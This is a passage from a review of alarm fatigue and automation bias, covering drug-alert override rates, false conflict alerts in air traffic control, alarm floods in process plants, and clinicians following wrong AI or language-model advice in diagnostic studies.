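| Remedy | a better detector or a higher threshold | fewer alerts at once, or more time for each | fewer repeats, or a new appearance |

A remedy for one mechanism can have no effect on another. Suppose a ward gets 40 alerts a shift, four of them real, and the hospital adds a second nurse to share them. Each nurse now has twice as much time per alert, but 90% of the alerts are still false. Giving the alerts a new colour might counter habituation for a while, but nurses would soon learn that alerts in the new colour are usually false too. Removing false alerts while keeping the real ones works against all three mechanisms.

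### Definitions and measures

Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, tried to build a common definition from 32 publications. This was difficult because many of the publications described the term only loosely or did not define it. Their working definition includes sensory overload, emotional strain and desensitisation as well as a weaker response to alarms, so two nurses could fit it for different reasons.

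*ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines alarm fatigue more narrowly, as a slower or less frequent response caused by exposure to too many alarms. To show fatigue in this sense, a researcher has to measure a change in response and show that the exposure caused it.

Michels and colleagues counted 27 ways of measuring alarm fatigue, of which 16 were questionnaires. Nine studies used the same one, the Nurses' Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire. Only six observed alarms or responses directly, and two used laboratory tasks. Studies also disagree on whether experienced staff have more alarm fatigue. One found more among staff with over ten years' experience, while others found less among experienced staff.

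In hospitals, the term also covers both messages from record software and alarms from bedside monitors. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue for separating the two. A monitor may sound because of a sensor fault that somebody has to fix at the bedside, while a drug alert interrupts a doctor who is typing a prescription, so a remedy that works for one may be useless for the other.

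Interviews show why questionnaires and records of behaviour can disagree. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospitals. Some doctors no longer noticed certain alerts, and others recognised an alert by its title or layout and closed it unread. Many who worked this way did not feel fatigued. Some of their colleagues felt fatigued because they put time and effort into reading alerts and working out the right response. A questionnaire would therefore identify the careful readers, while a log of dismissed alerts would identify the others.

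Some of the doctors said that making a mistake had broken their habit of clicking through alerts, but that the habit was likely to return. One described becoming complacent again after a long period without trouble. Others said that an alert they closed quickly could still be useful because it reminded them to think about the problem. These accounts come from a group of twenty volunteers, so they can't show how common any of these experiences is.

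### Where "49% to 96%" comes from

The usual behavioural measure for drug alerts is the override rate, the share of alerts after which the prescriber proceeds with the order unchanged. Articles on alert fatigue often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug alerts. This range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review of 17 papers. A table in van der Sijs's doctoral thesis shows which studies supplied the lowest and highest figures.

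The 49% comes from Abookire and colleagues (2000), who followed allergy alerts over five years. Prescribers overrode about half of the alerts for definite allergies at the beginning and 73% at the end. The 96% comes from a three-month primary care study by Weingart and colleagues (2003) and applies only to alerts for medium-severity drug interactions. Doctors in that study overrode 89% of high-severity interaction alerts and 85% of low-severity ones.

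Some figures in the table lie outside the range. In one study, prescribers overrode only 27% of alerts for serious overdoses. In another, they overrode 35% of interaction alerts, which van der Sijs attributes to how that study categorized its alerts. The range describes particular kinds of alert in particular places, so a hospital cannot use it to judge whether its own override rate is normal.

Later figures are similar. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one large hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

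The rise in overrides that Abookire and colleagues found looks like fatigue, since prescribers at the same organisation responded less to alerts over the years. Renewals could also have contributed, because prescribers override more alerts when they renew a drug the patient already takes, and renewals may have made up a growing share of orders as the records aged.

### When an override is correct

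A doctor may have good reason to override an alert. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, the allergy in the record may be an error, or the doctor may already be planning blood tests that would reveal a side effect. In a study by Weingart and colleagues, reviewers agreed with the doctor in 96% of the overrides of valid alerts they examined.

Suppose two doctors each get 100 alerts, ten of which call for a different prescription, and each doctor overrides 90. The first accepts the ten that matter. The second accepts ten at random, only one of which matters. Both have an override rate of 90%, so telling them apart requires someone to review the cases and decide which alerts called for a change.

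Oppenheim and colleagues measured how often doctors overrode alerts about doses for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 68% of all the alerts and 48% of the correct ones, which suggests that they could tell good alerts from bad to some degree. The 48% figure is more worrying, although a doctor can sometimes have a reason to keep a dose that the alert correctly flagged.

In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, and the share varied widely by type of alert. In one study of outpatients, reviewers judged 92% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, but only 12% of drug-interaction alert overrides. A hospital that pressed its doctors to override fewer alerts of every type would therefore be pressing them to accept many allergy alerts that they were right to dismiss.

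These judgements depend on the reviewers' criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers interaction alerts in primary care over the same period, 2009 to 2011, and doctors also overrode about 60% of them. Its reviewers examined 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate, compared with 12% in the other study. By their criteria, even these clinicians were usually right to override. The inappropriate overrides included combinations that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage the heart.

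Harm from overrides is uncommon, but frequent overrides can still lead to many adverse events. According to van der Sijs, adverse events followed between 2% and 6% of overridden alerts in three studies. Two of the studies also assessed whether the events were preventable. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other. At 0.8%, an organisation whose doctors override 10,000 alerts a year would have 80 preventable adverse events a year.

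### A test of overload against habituation

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues compared two of the mechanisms. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of primary-care centres in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for things like vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, but overall the clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

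Clinicians who got more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who would have accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14%. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year had no effect on acceptance.

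Ancker and colleagues interpret this as overload made worse by uninformative alerts. The result for repeats fits the other mechanisms equally well, since a reminder that was useless last time is both a kind of false alarm and an identical stimulus. The yearly number of patients is also a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when a reminder appeared. Low acceptance may also cause some of the repeats, because a reminder about a vaccine that the clinician never gives will probably come back at the next visit.

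A randomized trial of public-health messages, cited by Ancker and colleagues, provides better evidence that the number of messages itself matters. Each additional message per week lowered recipients' odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. But the trial measured memory, which doesn't establish whether a clinician acted on an alert, since a clinician can act on one and then forget it.

Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by looking at six reminders introduced during the study. If clinicians became used to them, acceptance should have been highest in the first months and then declined. Only the reminder about flu vaccines for people over 65 followed this pattern, probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

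Six new reminders are too few to rule out habituation. The typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have been used to the format before the new ones appeared. In another study cited by Ancker and colleagues, doctors' response rate to an alert asking them to refer patients to a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

### Air traffic controllers and false conflict alerts

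A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are on course to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to study 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. (The journal version gives 495 alerts and 45%.) For each alert, they recorded whether an aircraft changed course, how quickly it did so, and whether the two aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

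Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that false alerts had a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true alerts or respond to them later, and those facilities did not have more losses of separation. According to the records, controllers often redirected an aircraft before the alert came.

That habit probably explains the result. Controllers watch the traffic on radar throughout their shift, so they have good evidence of their own and can check an alert at a glance. A controller who doesn't respond to an alert may have already dealt with the problem. Ruskin and colleagues credit the controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the task, and they mention the possibility that false alerts even improve awareness of the traffic. An alert for two aircraft that pass fairly close resembles the understandable false alarms in Lees and Lee's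 driving simulator, which did not reduce drivers' trust.

The study is good evidence that a false-alert rate near 50% doesn't necessarily make skilled operators ignore alerts, but a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect. A PPV of 53% is also several times higher than the sepsis alerts' PPV.

The FAA examined safety alerts after several incidents in which controllers appeared not to have responded to them properly. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) matched voice recordings to 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts for aircraft en route between airports, or to 44% of those for aircraft near airports. None of these alerts involved an operational error. In 67% of the conflicts that controllers did respond to, they acted before the alert.

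Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. The higher figure combines the 62% of en route alerts that got no response with two thirds of the remaining 38%, for which the controller had already acted. A year later, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) classed only the alerts that got no response as unnecessary, which gives 62% en route and 44% near airports. These are not false-alarm rates in the usual sense, because many of the alerts correctly identified aircraft on converging paths.

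The absence of errors is reassuring about everyday work but is weaker evidence about rare failures. The sample contained roughly 300 unanswered conflict alerts. Even if one in 100 such alerts led to an error, a sample of that size would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes far worse conditions in a West African airspace. The system there produced 315 short-term conflict alerts between January and November 2023. Three controllers reviewed them all and found that 313, or 99.4%, were false.

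- In 229 cases there was only one aircraft. The system had received its position from both radar and the aircraft's own broadcasts, failed to match the two, and treated them as separate aircraft.
- In 29 cases there was no aircraft at the position of the alert at all.
- In 57 cases there were two aircraft, but only two of these pairs were too close together.

Controllers received about one alert a day for the whole airspace, so the number of alerts alone would not have overloaded them. If they stopped paying attention, the likely reason was the cry-wolf effect. In a survey of 26 controllers, 27% said they usually suppressed the alert, and the other 73% said they analysed it before acknowledging it. Nearly three quarters said the false alerts added to their workload, and 38% said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic.

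No incidents occurred during the 11 months. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts using other, more accurate alerts that look further ahead. Two true alerts are too few to show whether the controllers would respond to a real emergency, and the survey relied on controllers' own accounts, whereas Wickens and colleagues observed controllers' behavior. Still, the two studies are compatible, because controllers who can see the traffic may keep responding when half of the alerts are false, and some of them may stop when nearly all are.

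### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that monitors an organisation's computers for signs of attack. At the large operation mentioned earlier, about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a true attack, so an analyst who checked 100 alerts a day would find a real one about every 100 days. This job meets the conditions for all three mechanisms: very few real alerts, many alerts overall and frequent repeats of the same harmless event.

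There is much less evidence on how analysts respond to alerts than on how doctors or controllers do. *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) reports a survey of 168 security leaders at a trade fair in June 2026. Asked what wastes the most time in their teams, 26% named chasing false positives and low-priority alerts, and 25% named checking whether risks are real. Filigran, which ran the survey, sells security software and so has a commercial interest in the answers. The questions were about wasted time, so the results cannot show whether that wasted time causes analysts to miss attacks.

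Analysts may do worse than air traffic controllers because their alerts take longer to check. An analyst often has to gather evidence from several programs. In the Filigran survey, 17% of respondents named combining this data by hand as the biggest waste of time.

### Alarm floods in process plants

In a refinery or chemical plant, one fault can set off dozens of alarms. A failed pump reduces the flow in a pipe, the low flow changes the pressure and temperature of the equipment downstream, and each of these readings has its own alarm. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Most alarms in a flood like this can be accurate, meaning that the reading has crossed its limit, so a higher PPV would not solve the operators' overload.

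Engineers responded with limits on the number of alarms. The main guides are EEMUA 191, which a British association of equipment users first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, a 2009 standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable. Under ISA-18.2, about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage, and more than ten in that time counts as a flood.

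A plant with 144 alarms a day meets the average limit of one every ten minutes, even if 100 of them come within the same ten minutes, so the guides also set targets for peaks. A plant can still meet every limit by deleting alarms that operators need, so engineers review each alarm and decide whether to keep it, a process called alarm rationalisation.

It is harder to establish whether operators respond better in plants that meet the limits. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) points out that plants store records of what operators do after alarms but rarely analyse them. These records could show how long operators take to react and which alarms they silence, without a questionnaire. The paper also describes a difficulty that rate limits do not address. Operators in highly automated plants may watch for long periods with little to do and then have to diagnose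 a fault as soon as an alarm sounds.

### What reduces the burden

The most direct remedy is to remove alerts that require no action. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. The share could have fallen this much even if the pharmacists paid no more attention than before. Suppose they override 93 of 100 alerts and accept seven. If the hospital deletes 50 of the 93 and they treat the rest as before, they override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. The pharmacists would have gained time, but to show that they also paid more attention, the hospital would have to find that they accepted more of the alerts that mattered.

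*Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs) found that turning off interaction alerts for a whole hospital was problematic, because doctors differed in what they knew about drugs and departments differed in how they monitored patients. An alert about a drug that affects the kidneys may be unnecessary on a ward that tests kidney function every day but important on one that does not. In the New York data, nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts about four times as often as doctors did, which may reflect differences in training. Instead of turning off an alert everywhere, a hospital could turn it off only for certain departments or send it to a pharmacist who checks such cases once a day.

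Suppressing repeats looks promising, especially for drug alerts. After overriding a drug alert once, the New York clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, so hiding the repeats would have lost one acceptance in every 1,000. They overrode 88% of repeated reminders, so hiding those would have lost 12 acceptances in every 100. Repeating a reminder can be useful because, for example, a patient who refuses a vaccine in October may agree in November. Even for drug alerts, a hospital would want the alert to return if the dose or the patient's condition changed.

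If repeated reminders cause lower acceptance, reducing them from 26% to 16% of all reminders would raise the typical acceptance rate from 19% to about 24%. Ancker and colleagues recommend reducing repeats, but they observed clinicians without changing the system, so a trial is still needed to test this estimate.

Another option is to delay an alert briefly and cancel it if the problem goes away. About a third of the conflict alerts in the FAA data were so short that the controller must already have acted or the situation must have resolved itself. A delay would remove many of these, but it would also make every real warning come later. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close 2.5 nautical miles in ten seconds, half of the usual five-mile separation. A ten-second delay would matter much less for a sepsis alert, which predicts events hours ahead.

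Tiers give serious alerts a more prominent form than minor ones, and the evidence for them is mixed. In one study in van der Sijs's table, prescribers overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts and 53% of less serious ones. They also overrode 85% of serious interaction alerts and 93% of less serious ones. In Weingart and colleagues' study, however, doctors overrode high-severity interaction alerts slightly more often than low-severity ones. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the tier, because doctors have more reason to accept a serious alert whatever it looks like. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiment, adding a third level brought no overall benefit. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend alerts that become more conspicuous as a conflict gets closer, but they did not test such alerts.

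Muting removes true and false alarms alike, as it did in the Berlin sepsis data. Permanent muting is the most dangerous kind, and operators may resort to it when an organisation leaves false alarms uncorrected. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerting, 30 of which reported mostly negative effects, and describes cases in which people deliberately disabled alarms because of earlier fatigue among nurses. Ruskin and colleagues report that the combustible gas alarm on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had been off for a year before the 2010 disaster so that false alarms would not wake the crew. Allendoerfer and colleagues propose a snooze function for air traffic control that automatically brings back a muted alert if the situation meets further criteria.

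When false alerts share a technical cause, fixing it can remove most of them without hiding any real ones. In the West African airspace, 258 of the 315 alerts came from the mismatch between radar and broadcast positions. Correcting it would have left 57 alerts in 11 months, about one every six days, and raised the PPV from 0.6% to 3.5%. Controllers caused some of the remaining false alerts by closing an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace. Diack and colleagues recommend instructing controllers to wait until the aircraft has crossed the boundary.

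## Over-reliance: following wrong alerts and trusting silence

Over-reliance, which researchers often call automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong alert despite evidence against it, such as giving antibiotics because of a sepsis alert when the tests in the chart point to a viral infection. An error of omission is missing a hazard because the system did not flag it, such as sending a feverish, confused patient home because no alert appeared.

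An operator makes an error of commission by acting on a false alert without using better evidence that was available. A nurse who answers a false alert, examines the patient and finds nothing wrong has not made this error.

### Complacency as a choice about attention

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. It can begin as a sensible use of limited time. Suppose a nurse needs five minutes to examine a patient who has no alert, and always recognises sepsis. At the NPV of 98.5% in the Boston-area example, the nurse would find one case every five and a half hours of checking. At an NPV of 99.9%, finding one would take 83 hours, so the nurse would do better to spend the time on patients with known problems. If the NPV then falls to 98%, checking would find a case about every four hours. But a nurse who has stopped examining patients without alerts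 has little chance of noticing the change.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes how over-reliance develops. An operator with several tasks pays less attention to the data behind the system's output. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the operator has no reason to check more often, and attention falls further until a failure becomes obvious. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. In the studies they reviewed, complacency appeared when people had competing tasks, and it affected experts as well as novices.

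Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that researchers cannot infer complacency from a missed failure. Even an operator who checks a gauge at the optimal rate will miss a failure that occurs between two checks. To show complacency, a researcher has to establish how often the operator should have checked the gauge, and many early experiments did not do this.

### Why reliable systems are hard to supervise

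An operator who handles 50 cases a day sees five errors a day from a system that is right 90% of the time. If the system is right 99.9% of the time, the operator sees one error every 20 days. The better system gives the operator far fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like and to practice catching them.

Operators who rely on alerts may also lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for finding polyps. In colonoscopies done without the aid, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28% of procedures before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall.

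*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much worse an aid must get before people notice. It reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right either 75% or 90% of the time during training. Over the next 100 trials, the aid's accuracy stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants verified its outputs and pressed a button if they thought it had got worse. The table gives the fitted model's estimate of the chance that a typical participant had pressed the button by the end.

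| Actual fall in accuracy | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Accuracy had to fall by 2.5 points for participants to have an even chance of reporting a decline within 100 trials if the aid started at 75%, and by 4.6 points if it started at 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record leads people to dismiss early errors as chance. But the figure for the weaker aid is lower partly because of false reports, since nearly a third of participants would have reported a decline when there was none. People were better at telling a five-point fall from no fall when the aid started at 90%. This makes sense because such a fall raises the expected number of errors per 100 trials by half, from 10 to 15, but by only a fifth for the weaker aid, from 25 to 30.

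Participants in both conditions were slow to detect a decline, even though they knew one was possible and were looking for it. After 20 trials, a typical participant had only about a 14% chance of having reported even a ten-point fall. Nurses who rarely learn which patients without an alert later developed sepsis would probably need far longer. A hospital is more likely to detect drift in a score by recalculating its sensitivity and PPV, as the San Diego team did every two weeks.

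### Searching for something rare

People often miss things they rarely find, with or without an alerting system. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded stronger evidence before reporting one, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from harmless items. The increase in evidence demanded was very large, but the pooled estimate may be too high because small studies found larger increases than large ones.

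A higher cutoff alone can produce that many misses. Suppose a searcher's evidence averages 2.5 standard deviations higher for targets than for harmless cases. With a cutoff halfway between the two averages, the searcher misses 11% of targets and raises false alarms on 11% of harmless cases. Raising the cutoff by 0.75 standard deviations increases misses to 31% and reduces false alarms to 2%. Under signal detection theory, the cutoff should rise somewhat as targets become rarer, but it is a mistake to raise it further than the harm of a miss justifies.

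Telling people after every trial whether they were right made the shift larger. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn the outcome. They found no reliable difference between novices and professional radiologists or baggage screeners.

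Hazards are already rare, and they are rarer still among the cases an alerting system does not flag, as in the Boston-area stays. With a more sensitive detector, a person reviewing the unflagged cases would find a hazard even less often, and might come to need stronger evidence before acting.

### What the 70% figure means

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon used 35 data points from 20 studies to fit a line relating an aid's accuracy to its benefit over working without one. The line crossed zero at about 70% accuracy, below which an aid tends to do more harm than good. This threshold is often quoted as 70% to 75%.

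People can ignore a bad aid, so if they do worse with it than without it, that implies they kept relying on it. Wickens and Dixon compared this to clinging to a concrete life preserver. The aid's accuracy also mattered more when people were busy, probably because they could not spare the attention to do its job themselves.

The 70% figure is the share of all cases that an aid gets right, mostly in experiments where hazards were common, and not a minimum PPV. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the system with the lower threshold is right about 89% of them, although its PPV is only 16%. A system that never gave an alert would be right about 97% of them but would be useless. An accuracy above 70% doesn't make an aid safe either, because the crossing point is an average and should depend on how well people do alone. A radiologist who is right 95% of the time could do worse by following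 an aid that is right 80% of the time, while someone who would otherwise guess could do better with an aid that is right 65% of the time.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group of radiologists graded correctly.

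| | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These drops probably overstate the harm of wrong advice. They are measured from the scores in the first column, which correct advice may have raised, rather than from scores for unaided reading.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with marks from a commercial AI product and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature. The table shows results without the AI, then with it.

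| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely marked arteries rated certainly clear | 63% → 23% | 60% → 47% | 63% → 63% |
| Follow-up MRI scans recommended for them | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Aneurysms found | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity per patient | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |

Following the AI led the inexperienced readers to call for unnecessary scans, but without it they had missed nearly a third of the aneurysms. Whether the AI helped them overall depends on how much worse a missed aneurysm is than an unneeded MRI. Each group had only three readers, and the fall in specificity was not statistically significant.

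Comments from the readers in Kim and colleagues' study suggest a risk of errors of omission, which the study was not designed to test. Many readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software for high sensitivity, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

In a study of 60 mammograms, the AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and gave false positives in another 14. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that in the cases the AI missed, unaided radiologists had a 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it. The researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* advise manufacturers to reduce misses first, because readers may dismiss false positives. When the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to show the reader where to look.

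However, readers do not always dismiss false marks. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, they agreed with about three quarters of the AI's false positives and 70% of its misses. Some of these readers would probably have made the same errors alone, so the percentages do not measure how often the AI misled them.

Withholding doubtful output can keep operators from following wrong alerts but lead some to trust silence instead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with 259 clinicians, of whom 78 had used a decision-support tool before. Inaccurate AI output reduced accuracy by 9 percentage points in the experienced group and 12 points in the others. When the system withheld its output instead, the experienced group's accuracy recovered fully, but the others regained only 3 points.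 The inexperienced group's miss rate was 13 points higher than without any AI, while the experienced group's was 2 points higher. Clinicians new to such tools may have taken the missing output as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### When advice comes with reasons

Chatbots and other language models give advice in fluent prose, which can make a wrong answer persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained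 them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where a physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer.

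Physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the model, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. Inattention alone doesn't easily explain these reversals, because the physicians had examined the sources and rated each one. Parasuraman and Manzey's account fits an operator who never looks at the evidence better than it fits one who reads it and finds it convincing. It is uncertain whether the sources changed the physicians' minds, though, because those who already found the model's answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously.

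### How often this causes harm

Experiments that make a third or half of the advice wrong measure how people respond to errors, but not how much harm a tool causes in practice, which also depends on how often the tool is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. By the researchers' strict definition, pathologists made a diagnosis worse by adopting a wrong prediction in 12 readings, about one for every ten wrong predictions.

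A low error rate is better overall, but it could make each error more dangerous. A pathologist who sees one wrong prediction in every 44 readings has less reason to become suspicious than a participant in an experiment with many wrong suggestions.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed mammograms after a person or an AI had given a first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI than from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (81% compared with 85%), because it raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose.

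Experience usually reduces the harm from wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8% across all participants and by 9.6% among students. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the AI's misleading effect was greatest among medical students and disappeared among doctors with at least 11 years' experience. Experts can more easily recognise that a feature marked by the AI is harmless. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites some experiments in which hurried people relied more on automation and others in which they relied on it less.

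### Training with failures

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, but the training did not completely prevent them from following a false diagnosis.

General instruction is not enough either. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

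Warnings about individual cases may help even after training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians in which three of the six ChatGPT recommendations contained errors. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues together, it is unclear which one helped.

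### Planted test cases

Many countries require airports to project stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and other threats onto some images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a planted threat, the system immediately shows that it was a test. Airports use the results to train screeners and find those who perform poorly. The planted threats might also help screeners find real ones by making threats seem less rare.

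*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 102 students, who looked for a T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 real displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback on them. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among the real ones and gave feedback after each extra display. The others got a single block of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T. Both methods helped students find more of the real Ts than in a block without extra displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

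The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When students looked for both Ts and Os, they improved more at detecting the letter that appeared more often in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew students' gaze towards similar shapes but did not lead them to inspect more items. At an airport, planted guns might therefore do little to help a screener find an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

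Planting enough cases could also add a lot of reading work. The scattered displays raised the share containing a T from 10% to 25%. A breast-screening service with five cancers per 1,000 scans would have to add about 330 scans with known cancers to every 1,000 to reach 25%, or about 47 to reach 5%.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving searches for rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. Those bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) points out that planted threats sometimes look unrealistic.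 A screener who learns to spot the artefacts could score well on the tests without getting better at finding real weapons.

An organisation could test operators for errors of omission by planting hazards without an alert, and for errors of commission by planting harmless cases with one. This is feasible with stored scans or computer logs, but it is hard to plant a case of sepsis on a hospital ward.

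### Judging the case first

An operator who records a judgement before seeing the system's output has at least looked at the evidence independently. Physicians in the dermatology study did this, but still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model wrongly disagreed. Since every physician answered first, the study cannot show whether doing so made them less likely to follow the model's errors.

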